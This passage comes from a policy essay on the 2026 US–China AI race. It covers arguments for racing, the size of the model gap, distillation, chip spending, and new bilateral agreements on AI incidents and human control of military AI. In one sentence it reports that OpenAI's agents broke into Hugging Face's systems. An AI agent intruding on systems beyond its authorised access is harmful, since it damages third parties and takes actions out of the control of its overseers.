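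Aschenbrenner argued for speed partly for the sake of safety. He wrote that a country with a healthy lead could "cash in" part of it by slowing down at the most dangerous stage to work on alignment. Without a lead, it would have to choose between safety and defeat. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it could offer China a share of the benefits and a promise that nobody would interfere in its affairs. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology. Under Amodei's similar "entente strategy" of the same year, a group of democracies would develop AI quickly, keep key chips from their rivals, and offer the benefits to countries that accepted their terms. Altman has also said that a more democratic world depends on democracies reaching AGI first, according to *Against racing to AGI*.

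Rendall and colleagues reply that the plan needs too many things to go right. China would have to hold off attacking while the United States approached superintelligence, and then accept American terms. The American government would have to use its position to promote safety. They add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help someone set up a dictatorship in the United States. They also write that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be properly aligned. That is too harsh, since Trump ordered reviews in June 2026 and his Action Plan includes research on controlling AI, but those measures are far weaker than the safety effort Aschenbrenner had in mind.

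### A three-month lead

By late 2026 the American lead was small. In "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?" (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download, was about three months behind the best models sold to the public. In October, the research group Epoch AI had estimated the gap in cybersecurity skills at six to seven months. Both figures compare only released models. The leading American companies have stronger unreleased ones, so the true gap may be larger.

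A lead of that size weakens Aschenbrenner's argument about safety. If the United States is three months ahead, it can use at most three months for extra safety work before China catches up, and it can't also use those months to secure a decisive military advantage. Three months might help fix known faults in a model, but they are unlikely to be enough to solve alignment. An agreement by both countries to slow down could allow far more time for safety work than using up the whole lead.

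The small gap also counts against predictions that leaders would pull away. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes Anthropic's pitch to investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would get too far ahead for anyone to catch. This has not happened yet, but it still could, since METR has found that AI is now speeding up AI research at Anthropic.

But the gap also complicates the argument that the race isn't real. If Chinese companies can stay within a few months of the leaders while their government concentrates on factories and hospitals, they might come very close if it decided to race. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says China is near enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. In the formal models, competitors in that position have the most reason to cut corners.

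Some of the closeness comes from copying. Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic's report that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Training one model on another's answers is called distillation. In November 2026 an American official told Reuters that Washington saw distillation as the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. To the extent that the official is right, faster American progress also speeds up China's, and the size of the gap is weak evidence of how hard China is trying.

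The gap in spending is much larger than the gap between the models. In February 2025 Alibaba promised 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) for AI and cloud computing over three years. Amazon planned nearly four times that in capital spending for 2026 alone, although its figure also covers warehouses and other things. China's state-owned banks could narrow the gap. Bank of China has announced 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) of financing for AI and robotics, though that is still less than Amazon planned to spend in a year.

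Low Chinese spending could equally mean that China doesn't want superintelligence enough to pay for it or that export controls have kept it from buying the chips. Chinese purchasing helps to show which is right. A government in a desperate race would presumably take every H200 it could get while its own industry caught up. China's government has instead put future independence ahead of getting more computing power now, which suggests that it doesn't expect the next year or two to decide everything. Chinese companies rent computing power abroad, so they seem to be in more of a hurry. The United States tightened its rules in November because of this renting.

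Chinese companies also publish many of their best models for anyone to download. This helps them win customers and weaken American competitors, but it is an odd way to treat a technology that is supposed to give one country lasting dominance. They may be holding better models back, as American companies do, but a secret national project would need the same scarce chips and engineers these companies use.

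Computing power could matter more once AI does most of the research, because every AI researcher needs chips to run on. Two countries with equally good models but different numbers of chips could then progress at very different speeds. This is the strongest reason to think that the United States could still gain a lasting lead, and that China would see it coming and try to stop it. Arbel and Tokson doubt it, partly because clever methods can make up for a shortage of chips, as DeepSeek's did. No country has yet had an intelligence explosion, so the small gap between the two countries in 2026 doesn't show which view is right.

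On the present evidence, the two countries are competing hard for markets, military uses and technological independence, and several companies are racing to build AGI. There is little support for the claim that China's government is racing for superintelligence. If it decided to, its shortage of chips would keep it from building the necessary data centres immediately, which would give the United States some warning.

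### Talks in the middle of the race

The two governments agreed to new talks on AI in 2026 despite that year's race rhetoric. Their first official talks on AI, in May 2024, had produced no major agreement, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Trump and Xi agreed to start the new dialogue when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and China's Foreign Ministry confirmed it on 19 May (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). Two days later Trump called off the signing of the order on AI reviews, citing America's lead.

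He combined the two approaches again in September. On the 24th, two days after Trump repeated his slogan at the United Nations, Xi said at the White House that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The summit ended the next day with two agreements on AI.

Each government put these agreements in its own written text, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The governments set up a dialogue to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, and agreed to establish a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and China's State Council promised it "in November". The White House also announced that the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "AI",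 but the Chinese government's English text still used "AI".

The published wording commits neither country to much, because it does not define an incident or set a deadline for reporting one. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which to share. He expected one trigger to be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. That became a practical concern in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Without a channel for reporting incidents, a government that traced such an attack to the other country might mistake an accident for an act of war.

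The agreement Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen in November is much less certain. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also quotes him describing a narrower rule in the same interview, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would require a person to be involved when a drone chooses a target, while the second might let the drone choose alone if a person had ordered the operation.

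Voice of America reported that the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. China's account of the meeting repeated Xi's September statement that AI should stay under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the rule would work or how anyone would check compliance. In November 2024, Biden and Xi had reached a narrower but clearer understanding that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House published it at the time.

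Bessent insisted that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition", and said in the same interview that American companies had to keep their lead. The Commerce Department had tightened the chip controls four days earlier. Chinese experts also accept that the two countries can cooperate while competing. Xiao (2026), at Tsinghua University, argues for this kind of practical cooperation in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*.

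This is good evidence that a leader can talk about winning without closing off negotiations, but weaker evidence that such talk does them no harm, because nobody knows what the two governments would have agreed to without it. McGuire thinks the modest results of September may be close to the most the relationship allows. So far neither country has had to delay a model or give up building a data centre. A president who had promised to win would find an agreement requiring such sacrifices much harder to defend at home than an agreement to set up a telephone line.
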